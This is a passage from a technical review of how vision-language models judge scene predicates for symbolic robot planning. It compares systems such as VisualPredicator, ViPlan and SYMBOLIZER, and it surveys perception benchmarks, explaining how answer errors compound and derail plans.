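| Cover (put blocks on targets) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 68.0 |
| Blocks (build towers) | 96.0 | 7.2 | 94.0 | 1.3 |
| Cover Heavy (some blocks too heavy to lift) | 97.0 | 46.0 | 100.0 | 36.7 |
| Coffee (fill two or three cups) | 65.3 | 68.0 | 99.3 | 0.0 |
| Balance (equalise two plates) | 100.0 | 20.0 | 100.0 | 25.3 |

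Liang and colleagues describe VisualPredicator's solve rates as near-perfect and similar to those of the hand-made model. This is fair for four domains but not for Coffee, where VisualPredicator solved about a third fewer tasks than the hand-made model and slightly fewer than the version with features only. The visual predicates didn't raise the solve rate there, even though the paper singles out Coffee as a case where object positions can't reliably show whether the jug is in the machine. The predicates did reduce average planning time from 3.3 seconds to about 1 second.

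The Coffee percentages also don't fit 250 runs, because no whole number out of 250 gives 65.3 or 99.3 per cent. They match 98 and 149 out of 150, which suggests three seeds instead of five. If so, a single failed learning run could account for most of the shortfall.

The features-only version removes both VLM questions and derived predicates, so comparing against it can't show how much each contributes. In Balance, the robot starts with predicates such as DirectlyOn and Holding, and the ones it has to invent, OnPlate and BlocksDistributedEvenly, contain no VLM calls, so the gain there probably comes from the logic. Cover Heavy gives better evidence that VLM questions help, since its numerical features don't include a block's weight. The operator learner also affects the results. Without its preference for short preconditions, the solve rate fell to 12 per cent in Blocks and 46 per cent in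 Cover Heavy.

VisualPredicator also did better in every domain than ViLa, the VLM planner from the previous section, and MAPLE, which learns by trial and error which skill to choose. ViLa again tried to pick up blocks when the robot was already holding one, and it tried to pull blocks from the middle of a stack. However, Liang and colleagues gave ViLa no demonstrations and no new images between steps. MAPLE's implementation could not handle additional objects, so it faced only tasks like those in training, but it still did poorly.

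The robot could carry out up to 8 plans per task, or 100 in Coffee, and the task counted as solved if one of them reached the goal. In the kitchen experiments with pix2pred, each method had only one plan.

### Good proposals that the VLM could not evaluate

The most informative failures came from Cover Heavy, where Liang and colleagues first made the light and heavy blocks look like different materials, such as wood and metal. The VLM proposed the predicates the robot needed, IsWood and IsMetal, but could not apply them accurately or consistently enough to build a useful model. The problem persisted with white and black blocks and was solved only when the researchers switched to green and red ones.

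In Coffee, the VLM could not reliably tell whether the jug was full, so the researchers supplied JugFilled themselves. Selection normally discards predicates with erratic labels, and the VLM may later propose a better-worded version, but this doesn't help when no wording works. Liang and colleagues partly blame the simulator's poor graphics and expect better results with real images. They also suggest giving each atom a probability instead of a plain true or false.

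A person reading the code for IsMetal would have found nothing wrong with it, because the function crops the image to a block and queries the vision-language model about whether the block is metal, as it should. They could have found the fault only by comparing the function's answers with the actual blocks.

### Reading a learned predicate

JugInMachine, from Coffee, has more logic to inspect. The function first runs another predicate, RobotHolding, on the jug. If RobotHolding returns true, JugInMachine returns false. A comment in the code gives the reason, which is that a jug in the robot's hand can't be in the machine. If RobotHolding returns false, the function crops the image to the jug and the machine and queries the VLM about whether the jug is inside.

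The comment is wrong when the robot has pushed the jug into the machine but not yet let go. The function also uses the first robot on the simulator's list, which could be the wrong one in a kitchen with two. If RobotHolding is true by mistake, JugInMachine is false whatever the image shows. A reader can find all these problems without running the program, but can't tell from the code how the VLM interprets "inside", for example whether a jug standing just in front of the machine would count.

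The learned operators suggest that JugInMachine was evaluated wrongly at least once. One of the two operators for switching on the machine deletes JugInMachine, as if the jug left the machine when the coffee started. The jug presumably stayed where it was. According to the code, the predicate's value changed either because RobotHolding wrongly became true or because the VLM changed its answer about the image. A reader could tell which from a log of the intermediate values, but if the VLM was responsible, there would be no further code to read.

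Pouring has four operators with identical preconditions. Their effects differ on whether the jug still contains coffee and whether the robot is still holding it. A reader can see that these can't all be correct for the same pour, but the planner treats each as a valid option.

Reading the code can also show that a predicate's name is misleading. JugTilted returns true if the jug's rotation value differs from zero by more than 0.1, and according to a comment, this assumes that zero means upright. But in Coffee the jug may start out turned, so the robot has to twist it before picking it up. "Turned" may therefore be a better description than "tilted", which someone who saw only the name would have no reason to suspect.

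The paper's abstract lists "improved interpretability" among its results, but Liang and colleagues did not measure it. They measured solve rates, the number of plans tried, search nodes and planning time. The claim rests on the predicates being written as short programs, which makes their logic easier to interpret but not the VLM's answers. A direct test would give people the learned programs, some with planted faults, and count how many faults they found.

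Outside robotics, *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (Wüst, Stammer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with a similar division of labour. Given a few images that fit a hidden rule and a few that don't, the system searches for a program that separates them. In each program, the VLM only lists what an image contains, and ordinary code checks that list against a rule. In one example, a VLM working alone proposes that the matching images contain candles, although one of the other images has candles too. The system's program requires both candles and a birthday cake. With InternVL3-8B, one of the smaller models tested, the system raised average accuracy over five datasets from 57.4 to 70.9 per cent.

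Wüst and colleagues also edit the vocabulary and functions available to the programs so that they don't rely on shortcuts, which are features that match the rule only by coincidence. An engineer could likewise edit a robot's predicates by deleting a line or changing a threshold. But someone has to notice the shortcut first, and a shortcut inside the VLM's own answers would not appear in the program.

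## ViPlan: what wrong answers do to a plan

When pix2pred or VisualPredicator fails a task, the cause may be a missing predicate, a faulty operator or a wrong truth value. In a simpler design, people write the predicates and operators, and the VLM only answers questions about the image. If the robot fails, a wrong answer is the most likely cause, so this design is useful for studying how wrong answers affect a plan.

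### One question for every atom

*S3E*, by Azran, Goshen and colleagues, describes a system of this kind. Software turns each predicate into a question in plain English, fills in the objects and sends the questions to a VLM with a camera image. In one demonstration, a robot arm works at a table divided into a blue section and a white section. On the table are a green mug, a water bottle, a red can and a spray bottle. The scene has 13 atoms. Eight record whether an object is in a particular section, four record whether the robot is holding a particular object, and one records whether its gripper is empty. When the robot picks up the spray bottle, three of the 13 answers change: the bottle is no longer in the blue section, the gripper is no longer empty, and the robot is holding the bottle. Anyone with the photographs could check all 13 answers.

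Azran and colleagues report a precision of over 90 per cent in simulation and on a real robot. Precision usually means the share of the VLM's "true" answers that are correct. It doesn't measure how often the VLM labels true atoms false, an error that can harm a plan just as much.

The number of questions is also a problem. With 10 objects, five predicates that take one object produce 5 × 10 = 50 atoms. Five predicates that take two objects add 5 × 10 × 9 = 450, because each object can pair with nine others and the order matters. The robot therefore needs answers to 500 questions every time it assesses the scene, or 2,000 with 20 objects.

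*DKPROMPT* (2024) describes a method that asks only about the preconditions and effects of the current action. Software extracts the questions from the PDDL file and sends them to the model with a small image from the robot's current view. Before PutInside(cup, cabinet), the system would check that the robot is holding the cup and that the cabinet is open. Afterwards, it would check that the cup is inside, that the hand is empty and that the robot is no longer holding the cup. This takes five questions instead of 500, but the robot won't detect anything outside the action's listed preconditions and effects, such as a bowl that its arm knocked over on the way.

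On five simulated household tasks, DKPROMPT did much better than a VLM that chose the actions itself. However, DKPROMPT could replan after an unexpected answer, while the VLM it was compared with was limited to a single plan. ViLa had the same limit in the pix2pred experiments.

### A benchmark for both designs

*ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) gave both designs the same chances to recover from mistakes. It calls them VLM-as-grounder, in which the VLM only supplies truth values, and VLM-as-planner, in which the VLM chooses the actions, as in ViLa. The benchmark came out in May 2025, and the 2026 revision of the paper includes newer models.

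The benchmark has two simulated domains with 75 tasks each, split equally into simple, medium and hard. In Blocksworld, the goal is to rearrange coloured blocks stacked in columns, and the image shows the whole scene. The only action moves a block to the top of another column. Its preconditions are that the block is clear (nothing is on top of it) and isn't already in that column. In the household domain, a robot sorts books, puts away toys or packs food, among other tasks. The robot has seven actions, such as grasping an object, opening a container and moving to another object.

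The grounder works in a loop:

1. The VLM answers a yes-no question about each atom, and the planner finds a plan.
2. Before each action, the VLM checks the preconditions.
3. After each action, the VLM checks the effects.
4. If an answer differs from what the operator predicts, the VLM goes through all the atoms again and the planner makes a new plan.

A VLM acting as planner receives the image, the goal, a description of the actions and a record of which earlier actions failed. In some variants it writes a whole new plan at every step, as ViLa does, and in others it writes only the next action. Either way, it gets a new image after each action. In both designs, the simulator rejects any action whose preconditions are actually false, and the scene doesn't change.

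In the household, much of the scene is out of view, so Merler and colleagues gave both designs privileged information, meaning facts taken directly from the simulator. For the grounder, the software fills in the atoms that the camera can't see. The planning VLM gets the same facts as text. The cup in the closed cabinet is then no longer a problem, because its location is included in those facts. Labelled boxes also mark objects that look identical, such as two copies of a book.

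Merler and colleagues screened 21 open models and ran the full benchmark on the best five, which had 27 to 78 billion parameters. Each design had four variants, some of which asked the VLM to reason in writing before it answered.

### Opposite results in the two domains

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the five models and four variants.

| Tasks | VLM-as-grounder | VLM-as-planner |
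|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, simple | 67 | 22 |
| Blocksworld, medium | 47 | 6 |
| Blocksworld, hard | 24 | 1 |
| **Blocksworld, all** | **46** | **9** |
| Household, simple | 11 | 58 |
| Household, medium | 1 | 27 |
| Household, hard | 3 | 18 |
| **Household, all** | **5** | **34** |

OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was not among the five, shows the same pattern. Averaged over the three levels, it solved 69 per cent of the Blocksworld tasks as a grounder and 13 per cent as a planner. In the household tasks, it solved 5 per cent as a grounder and 55 per cent as a planner. The older GPT-4.1 had similar scores. Both models are now well behind the best ones, so the percentages are less useful than the reasons the grounder and planner scores differ.

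In Blocksworld, the stronger models were almost always right about which block is on which and which column is to the left of another. In the household, even the best models were right less than 90 per cent of the time about whether one object is next to another, whether something is open and whether the robot can reach it. They did better on whether the robot is holding an object and whether one object is inside another. With the basic version of the grounder, the five models' accuracy over all household questions ranged from 46 to 80 per cent, depending on the model and difficulty.

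Merler and colleagues attribute part of this to ambiguity. The simulator has an exact rule for "next to", but neither the image nor the question includes it. If the VLM's answer differs from the simulator's for a book 30 centimetres from a lamp, the VLM may have perceived the scene correctly but used a different cutoff. A person auditing the log might use the same cutoff as the VLM and find nothing wrong, even though the robot's operators rely on the simulator's rule.

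### How errors add up

An episode, meaning one attempt at a task, can require up to 120 answers. As with the 65 atoms of the larger kitchen, the chance that all n answers are correct is pⁿ if each is correct with probability p and errors are independent. With 120 answers, this gives

0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 0.30 and 0.999¹²⁰ ≈ 0.89.

So a VLM that is right 99 per cent of the time would get through only 30 per cent of such episodes without an error. If any error made an episode fail, the VLM would fail the other 70 per cent. A VLM can therefore score very well on separate questions and still have a poor success rate.

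Real results don't follow the formula closely. InternVL3.5 38B, the best open model, answered 98 per cent of the questions correctly in the hard Blocksworld tasks. These tasks have six blocks and four columns, so describing the starting state takes at least 60 answers: 30 about which block is on which, 24 about columns and 6 about which blocks are clear. The formula gives a chance of 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.30 that these answers alone are all correct, but the model solved 60 per cent of the tasks.

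One reason is that errors are not independent. A model may get every question about a block in shadow wrong but answer the questions about the other blocks correctly. At the same accuracy, errors clustered in this way spoil fewer episodes. Suppose the 120 answers fall into 12 groups of 10, and each group is either all right or all wrong. With 99 per cent accuracy, the chance of an episode without errors is then 0.99¹² ≈ 0.89 instead of 0.30.

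The other reason is that many errors do no harm. In Blocksworld, the VLM has to judge which columns are to the left or right of others, but no action depends on this. Near-perfect answers to these easy questions raise the average accuracy without helping the robot. The harder question is whether a block is clear, which is a precondition of every move. These are the results for the hard Blocksworld tasks, in per cent:

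| Model | All questions correct | "Clear" correct | "On" correct | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 38B | 98 | 100 | 95 | 60 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98 | 95 | 98 | 36 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 98 | 81 | 98 | 8 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 93 | 69 | 90 | 0 |

The first three models have the same overall accuracy, but their success rates range from 8 to 60 per cent and rise with their accuracy on "clear". InternVL3.5 38B made more mistakes about which block is on which, but these seem to have lowered its success rate less. The accuracies may exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because a model that gets stuck may have to answer the same question repeatedly, and each wrong answer counts.

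Software could also work out "clear" from the answers about "on", as VisualPredicator does with its derived predicates. This would keep the two consistent but might not make them more accurate. With six blocks, a block is clear only if none of the other five is on it. Gemma-3 27B's answers about "on" are each 90 per cent reliable, so if its errors are independent, all five would be correct only 59 per cent of the time. That is worse than the 69 per cent it achieved when asked about "clear" directly.

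### Two failures, step by step

Merler and colleagues traced individual failures to the VLM answers that caused them. In one Blocksworld task, the plan requires moving an orange block to the second column. The block is at the top of its stack, but the VLM answers that it isn't, so the software records that it isn't clear. The planner rejects the move and finds no other plan, so the episode ends.

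A single answer can do this because, under the operator's definition, a block becomes clear only when the robot moves another block off it. If the abstract state has nothing on the orange block but lists it as not clear, no action can make it clear. If the VLM had also answered that a red block was on the orange one, the planner could have tried to move the red block first, and the next round of checks might have corrected the mistake.

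One household task requires two windows to be open. The first is already open, but the VLM answers that it isn't. Its written reasoning is that the panes line up with the frame and no gap is visible. A window can be opened only if it isn't already open, so the precondition appears to hold and the robot tries to open it. The simulator rejects the action and the scene doesn't change, so the VLM may well give the same answer about the same image. The robot can repeat the attempt until the episode ends.

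In both cases the VLM called a true atom false. The consequences differ because the operator for moving a block requires "clear" to be true, while the operator for opening a window requires "open" to be false. If the VLM wrongly judges a precondition unmet, the planner finds no plan, whereas if it wrongly judges one met, the robot attempts an action that can't succeed. To predict the damage from a wrong answer, an engineer therefore needs to know both how the operators use the atom and how often the VLM gets it wrong.

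The symbolic log would help in both cases, though in different ways:

| | Orange block | Window |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entry in the log | the block is not clear | the window is not open |
| What the robot does | stops, with no plan | tries the same action repeatedly |
| Clue that needs no image | the block is not clear, but nothing is on it (if the log has no such atom) | the simulator keeps rejecting an action whose preconditions appear to hold |
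| What the image shows | the orange block on top | the open window, if the view is clear enough |

A simple program could look for both clues and flag the contradiction about the orange block before the robot acted. The log doesn't show why the VLM misjudged the window. The written reasoning includes an explanation, but as with pix2pred's labels, it may not be what produced the answer.

When a VLM chooses the actions itself, a reader has less to check. The log contains the attempted actions and perhaps some prose about the plan, but no list of the VLM's judgments about the scene. In one Blocksworld episode, the VLM repeatedly tried to move a yellow block that wasn't free to move. A reader can see that the block was stuck, but has to guess whether the VLM misread the image or failed to apply the rule that only free blocks can be moved.

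Merler and colleagues also tried to break these loops by telling the grounder its earlier answers and warning it that one was probably wrong. This made almost no difference to the success rate, which stayed at 47 per cent in Blocksworld and rose from 4 to 5 per cent in the household.

The loop works better when an action fails but the VLM's answers are right. In another Blocksworld test, each action had a 10 per cent chance of failing. InternVL3.5 38B solved all the simple tasks, 88 per cent of the medium ones and 68 per cent of the hard ones, about the same as without failures. The checks after each action can catch a block that didn't move, but they rely on the same VLM whose wrong answers they are supposed to correct.

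### Planning without the picture

It's not clear how much vision contributes to direct planning's apparent advantage in the household domain. Merler and colleagues reran both designs with InternVL3.5 38B, replacing every image with a blank one and leaving the text unchanged. The model solved no tasks in either domain as a grounder. When it planned directly, its success rate fell from 16 to 4 per cent in Blocksworld but stayed at 24 per cent in the household domain.

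This is possible because the text includes the goal, what each action requires and changes, which earlier actions failed, and where the objects out of view are. For a task such as packing food into a box, a model could guess most of the plan from this. The grounder gets the same facts about hidden objects, but it has to read everything else from the image, and one misjudged atom can stop it. So the gap between 34 and 5 per cent partly reflects how well a model can guess from text, as well as how poorly it answers questions about images.

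Without images, the model solved more of the simple household tasks (16 of 25, up from 11) but fewer of the hard ones (none of 25, down from 5), even though its average stayed the same. The images may therefore have distracted the model in short tasks but been necessary in long ones, though this is only one model with 25 tasks at each level.

### Reasoning before answering

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, didn't help consistently. With the basic grounder, the success rate fell from 47 to 44 per cent in Blocksworld and rose from 4 to 6 per cent in the household. With VLMs that wrote a whole plan at each step, the rate rose from 7 to 10 per cent in Blocksworld but fell from 39 to 23 per cent in the household.

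Some of the damage came from models that reached their length limit before finishing. In one episode, a model did so by repeating the same paragraph 24 times. Qwen3-VL 32B was especially prone to this, and quadrupling the limit raised its success rate on household tasks from 20 to 35 per cent. The average over the five models rose only from 23 to 26 per cent, still far below the 39 per cent they averaged without reasoning.

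The five-model averages exclude GPT-4.1, which solved 11 per cent of the Blocksworld tasks when it planned without written reasoning and 48 per cent with it. On the household tasks, reasoning lowered its score from 59 to 45 per cent. Written reasoning may therefore help a capable model work out a sequence of moves, which is a different task from recognising what an image shows.

These results show that asking for an explanation is not a reliable way to correct perception. They don't directly contradict pix2pred, which found that describing the differences between two images gave better labels. ViPlan's grounder works from one image at a time, so it has no earlier image to compare.

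### Other ways to describe the scene

The ViPlan grounder queries the VLM separately about each atom. Later experiments suggest that this is a weak way to use a VLM and that it causes some of the errors.

Herzog, Liu and Wang (2025), in *Domain-Conditioned Scene Graphs for State-Grounded Task Planning*, replaced the questions with geometry. Their system builds a scene graph, which is a list of the objects in an image and the relations between them. An object detector draws a box around each object, and the system subtracts the coordinates of one box from those of another. It then finds the most similar pair of boxes in a single example image with known relations. If that pair satisfies "on", the system assigns "on" to the new pair too.

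They compared this with GPT-4o answering a yes-no question about each possible relation between the same detected objects. The table gives the percentage of tasks for which the planner found a correct plan.

| Domain | Comparison of boxes | GPT-4o, one question per atom |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 94 | 100 |
| Blocksworld | 86 | 32 |
| Tower of Hanoi | 65 | 24 |

Because GPT-4o answered the questions separately or in batches, its answers could contradict each other, for example by placing one disk on two pegs at once. The geometric method is also easier to inspect, since an engineer can look up which example pair decided the answer. But it only works for relations visible in the boxes' positions, so it can't tell whether a patty is cooked.

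*Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) had the VLM write the whole planning problem: the objects, the atoms true at the start, and the goal. The paper tested GPT-5.2 and the open model Qwen3-VL-235B on simulated blocks, 102 problems with photographs of real blocks, and 150 simulated household tasks. A camera on a robot arm photographed each real scene from four views, and the photographs included blur and hidden blocks.

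Five ways of producing the planning problem all beat direct planning on every benchmark. Asking about every possible atom, whether in one query or in separate queries, had no advantage over simpler methods. For GPT-5.2, writing the problem in a single step worked about as well as the other methods or better. Qwen3-VL-235B did better when it wrote a caption first, but captions generally more than doubled the amount of text.

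Both models left out true atoms more often than they added false ones. With one method, 89 per cent of the starting atoms that GPT-5.2 listed were correct, but it listed only 80 per cent of those it should have. In a typical omission, the model recorded that a block was on the table but not that it was clear. Planners treat missing atoms as false, so the block can't be moved, like the orange block in ViPlan. He and colleagues conclude that recognising relations is still the main obstacle for weaker models, while stronger ones have largely overcome it on simpler benchmarks.

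*SYMBOLIZER* (Azirar, Ajanovic and Blum, 2026) reports the highest scores on ViPlan. The VLM first lists the objects, then the true atoms. It can fill each place in a predicate only with a listed object of the right type, so it can't give an object a new name halfway through. The prompt includes a few worked examples but no operators. Instead, the planner tries actions in a simulator and favours the results that satisfy more of the goal.

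Azirar, Ajanovic and Blum also reran ViPlan's two designs with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the low-cost Google model they used themselves. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Tasks | SYMBOLIZER | ViPlan's grounder | ViPlan's planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, simple | 100 | 80 | 96 |
| Blocksworld, medium | 100 | 20 | 92 |
| Blocksworld, hard | 76 | 0 | 44 |
| Household, simple | 92 | 44 | 8 |
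| Household, medium | 88 | 48 | 0 |
| Household, hard | 40 | 0 | 0 |

With this model, direct planning did better in Blocksworld and the grounder did better in the household, the reverse of what Merler and colleagues found. Azirar and colleagues attribute the lower scores in their reruns to the cheap model, but this can't explain why direct planning in Blocksworld beat the best results they had from the original benchmark. Which design works better evidently depends on the model as well as the domain.

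In the household tasks, SYMBOLIZER received the starting state as a written description instead of an image, so its scores there test how well it reads text. Its simulator also determines what each action would do, so no one has to write preconditions and the VLM doesn't have to check them. This avoids both kinds of failure described above, but a robot in a real kitchen would need a simulator that matches the kitchen, and an auditor would have no operators to read.

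The VLM's lists of atoms were less reliable for images of simulated kitchens, where it did need the image to answer correctly. The three models tested had F1 scores between 0.70 and 0.85. The F1 score combines the share of listed atoms that are correct with the share of true atoms that are listed. On real photographs of blocks, the two Gemini models scored a perfect 1.00.

None of these household tests required the robot to look for missing information. ViPlan and SYMBOLIZER supplied the hidden facts, and He and colleagues used images that showed every relevant object in at least one view. The planners also received each atom as either true or false, although a later system, RoVLaP, reran ViPlan's household tasks with probabilities instead.

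## Perception tests: which questions vision-language models get wrong

ViPlan's accuracy figures show how often a VLM was wrong about "next to" or "open", but not why. The model may have missed the object, misjudged the distance or overlooked a word in the question. Researchers outside robotics have built tests that aim to isolate one kind of mistake at a time, and most use questions that resemble a robot's predicates.

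### Objects that are not there

The simplest mistake is to report an object that the image doesn't contain, which researchers call object hallucination. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, describe an automatic search for such mistakes. For each of 380 kinds of object, the main version of the search works as follows:

1. An image generator produces pictures for which the VLM answers yes to a question such as "Can you see a dining table in this image?", although a separate object detector finds no table.
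2. The software looks for similar real photographs in a huge web collection and keeps those that cause the same mistake.
3. It then retrieves photographs similar to those, to check that the mistake recurs, and sorts the results into groups.

For three open VLMs, this search and a simpler one based on text descriptions found more than 950,000 photographs in over 19,000 groups. Many of the mistakes involve objects commonly associated with what the photograph shows. PaliGemma, one of the three, reported a water cannon in photographs of fireboats and a cello in photographs of sheet music. Other mistakes are harder to explain, such as reporting a leopard in photographs of beads. When people checked a sample of PaliGemma's supposed mistakes, about 5 per cent of the photographs did contain the object and 8 per cent were ambiguous.

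A robot would make this mistake if it judged On(cup, table) true because the table held a saucer and a teapot. The planner would then send the robot to pick up a cup that doesn't exist. The two ViPlan failures described earlier began with the opposite error, a true atom judged false.

Augustin and colleagues also made a smaller test, for which people checked the images. GPT-4o-mini, the best model they tested on it, correctly answered no for 77 per cent of the photographs that didn't contain the object, and the small open model PaliGemma 2 for 41 per cent. These photographs had already misled two other VLMs, so the results show that different models tend to make mistakes about the same scenes. They don't measure how often a robot would hallucinate a cup in an ordinary kitchen.

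### Negation

Some predicates, such as HandEmpty(robot) and NothingAbove(block), are true when something is absent. A VLM that ignored the "no" or "not" in a question about one of these would give the opposite of the correct answer.

Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, tested negation with multiple-choice captions. Each image had four captions of the form "This image includes A", "This image does not include B" or "This image includes A but not B". On one set of photographs, CLIP chose correctly 82 per cent of the time when the right caption was affirmative, but only 3 per cent when it was negative. Guessing would give 25 per cent. CLIP did worse because it often chose a negative caption about something visible. For an image of a dog, it might choose "This image does not include a dog", which mentions the dog, over a correct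 caption that mentions only an absent cat.

CLIP's 3 per cent doesn't apply to the VLMs that robots use, however, because CLIP can't answer questions. It converts images and captions into lists of numbers and compares them. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 question-answering VLMs on 7,379 two-choice questions, made by negating questions from existing tests. The models were substantially less accurate on these than on the original questions. As models grew larger, they first got worse at negation and then better.

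An engineer can avoid much of this problem by asking the model whether the cabinet is open and letting ordinary software compute "not open". But if the software also treats Unknown as false, it will count a cabinet outside the camera's view as closed. Rewording also doesn't remove every error. ViPlan tests "clear" by asking whether a block is at the top of its stack, and the weaker models often got this wrong even though the question contains no "not".

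### Open and closed

*STATUS Bench* (Ukai, Kurita and Inoue, 2025) is the closest match to Open(cabinet) and Closed(cabinet). It uses 404 pairs of frames from videos that people recorded with wearable cameras. The frames in a pair look similar, but an object has changed state. In one pair, a cabinet is closed in the first frame and open in the second.

The VLM sees each frame separately and chooses between "A: a closed cabinet" and "B: an open cabinet". It then has to match each description to the right frame and, finally, say what changed between the two. GPT-4o, which pix2pred also used, was the best of the eight models tested:

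| What had to be correct | GPT-4o | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| The state in one frame | 64% | 50% |
| The states in both frames of a pair | 33% | 25% |
| All five answers about a pair | 11% | 1.6% |

If GPT-4o's errors on the two frames were independent, it would have got both right in 0.64² ≈ 41 per cent of pairs. It did worse because, like all the models, it tended to give the same letter for both frames, which accounted for 93 per cent of the wrong predictions. A model that always answers B gets exactly one frame of each pair right, so it scores 50 per cent on single frames without using the image.

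For each pair, Ukai and colleagues compared the probability the model gave "A" in the two frames, and assigned "A" to the frame where it was higher. This got both frames right in 74 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The probability had often moved in the right direction when the cabinet opened, but not far enough to change the answer, so a robot that records only the answer loses this information.

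### Humanity's First Exam

The models in these three tests are now old. The most useful recent evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models, including the strongest available in November 2026, on 544 questions that people find easy. In one question, the model has to count the coffee mugs that have no steam rising from them, and in another it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Of the 544 questions, 316 include an image.

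The questions come in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that need the same ability but change details such as the names, the layout or the picture. Four people answered each original question without tools, and Kelly and colleagues kept a family only if at least three of the four were right. People were right 91 per cent of the time on the questions that remained.

Each model answered every question six times. From these answers, Kelly and colleagues estimated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in total. This measure is strict. A model that answers three of the questions correctly every time and the fourth five times out of six scores one third on the family, because only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four of the six tries at the fourth question leave out the wrong answer.

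The table gives some of the results, in per cent. The last column covers questions about colours, counting, text in images, arrows and charts.

| Model | Correct on one try | All 16 correct | All 16 correct, vision families |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 90.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 | 77.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 | 69.9 |
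| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 | 62.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 18.6 | 4.1 |

The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on one try, but they got all 16 answers right only 86 per cent of the time on average. The cheap model in the last row did far worse. This matters because the best model may be too expensive for a robot that needs hundreds of answers each time it looks around.

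Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed, so the scores measure performance on known weak spots, not in everyday use. People answered each original question only once, so nobody knows how they would have done on the 16-answer measure.

### Why a robot depends on consistency

A single-try score of 97 per cent could describe two very different classifiers. One is always right about 97 atoms in 100 and always wrong about the other three. The other has a 3 per cent chance of error every time, whatever the atom. Suppose a robot checks Open(cabinet) after each of 16 actions. With the first classifier, the chance that all 16 answers are right is 97 per cent. With the second, it is

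0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61.

In the other 39 per cent of cases, the cabinet seems to close or open when nobody has touched it. A robot that replans after every unexpected change may then go back to open a door that is already open.

The current models fall between these two cases. If the top five models' errors were independent, we would expect from their single-try scores that they would give 16 correct answers in a row about 60 per cent of the time, but they did so 86 per cent of the time. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Asking again can help with the second kind of error. With the first, the robot would keep repeating its mistake, like the one in ViPlan that kept trying to open a window that was already open.

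The variants matter too, because a robot rarely sees the same image twice. Its arm moves, or a shadow falls across the door. When one of the 12 best models made mistakes in a family, they were usually all on one of the four questions, and different models often failed on the same one. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. The models answered that variant wrongly 78 times out of 108, and the other three questions 11 times in total. A predicate that works in three test scenes could therefore still fail in a fourth, and switching to another company's model might not help.

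### Where the errors come from

About 73 per cent of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam were errors of visual perception. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31 per cent of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23 per cent). Partly hidden or overlapping objects contributed to 16 per cent of the cases examined. Another AI model assigned these causes, so they are approximate, but a second model given the same task agreed with it 84 per cent of the time.

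People did best on the vision questions and worst on mathematics and step-by-step procedures, while the models did the reverse. Someone who finds it obvious that four mugs have no steam may therefore overestimate how reliably a VLM can detect this.

Misjudged depth may explain some of the position errors. In a photograph taken from slightly above, a cup appears higher than a plate whether it stands on the plate or behind it. *CueClash* (2026) reports that frontier VLMs' answers about three-dimensional relations stay close to what the flat layout of the image suggests. A classifier with this tendency could return true for On(cup, plate) when the cup is behind the plate.

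More reasoning helped the models much less with perception than with logic. The table shows the average rise in the 16-answer score across the 18 models when they used their highest reasoning setting instead of a low one.

| Kind of question | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 29.7 |
| Spatial reasoning | 13.1 |
| Reading text in images | 5.7 |
| Identifying colours | 4.9 |
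| Following arrows and pointers | 2.0 |
| Counting objects | 1.9 |

The spatial reasoning questions, which cover relations such as inside, behind and stacked, are the closest to On and Inside, and the gain on them was not negligible. Some of these questions describe the scene in words, though, which may account for part of the gain. Gemini 3.6 Flash also did worse with reasoning turned off entirely, scoring 15 per cent on vision families, compared with 31 per cent with a little reasoning and 29 per cent with a lot. This suggests that a robot would benefit from reasoning briefly before each answer but would gain little from reasoning for longer. *StateSight* (2026), a test of how well VLMs reconstruct spatial arrangements, likewise found that the models misread the image more often than they reasoned badly about it.

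### Did the step succeed?

A robot needs to know whether each action had its intended effects. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tests how well vision-language models judge this, using 2,197 recorded attempts by robot arms from 14 public sources. The model receives the instruction with a video or still images and decides whether the attempt succeeded. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that the model identifies correctly. Guessing gives 0.50.

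Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average score of the 13 models, 0.77, so it misjudged about one attempt in four. Scores depended mainly on what the model had to see, and were high when success meant that an object had visibly moved and low when it depended on contact. On assembly tasks, such as fitting parts into a board, no model scored above 0.60. A robot would therefore get much less reliable answers for Inserted(peg, hole) than for On(cup, table).

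The model's errors also tended to be false reports of success. In one example, a robot was supposed to pick up some grapes, but its gripper never closed. From one camera the grapes seemed to be between its jaws, while two others showed them still on the table. The model received all three views and answered that the attempt had succeeded. In a planning loop, that answer would set Holding(grapes) to true, and the robot would move its empty gripper to the box. In another case, an apple fell on the way to a bowl, but the model's written reasoning described it as clearly visible inside the bowl. The model's wrong answers came with longer reasoning than its right ones, so too little reasoning probably didn't cause the errors.

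Cropping the image to the region that determines the outcome, as VisualPredicator does, raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 judgements but made 160 correct ones wrong.

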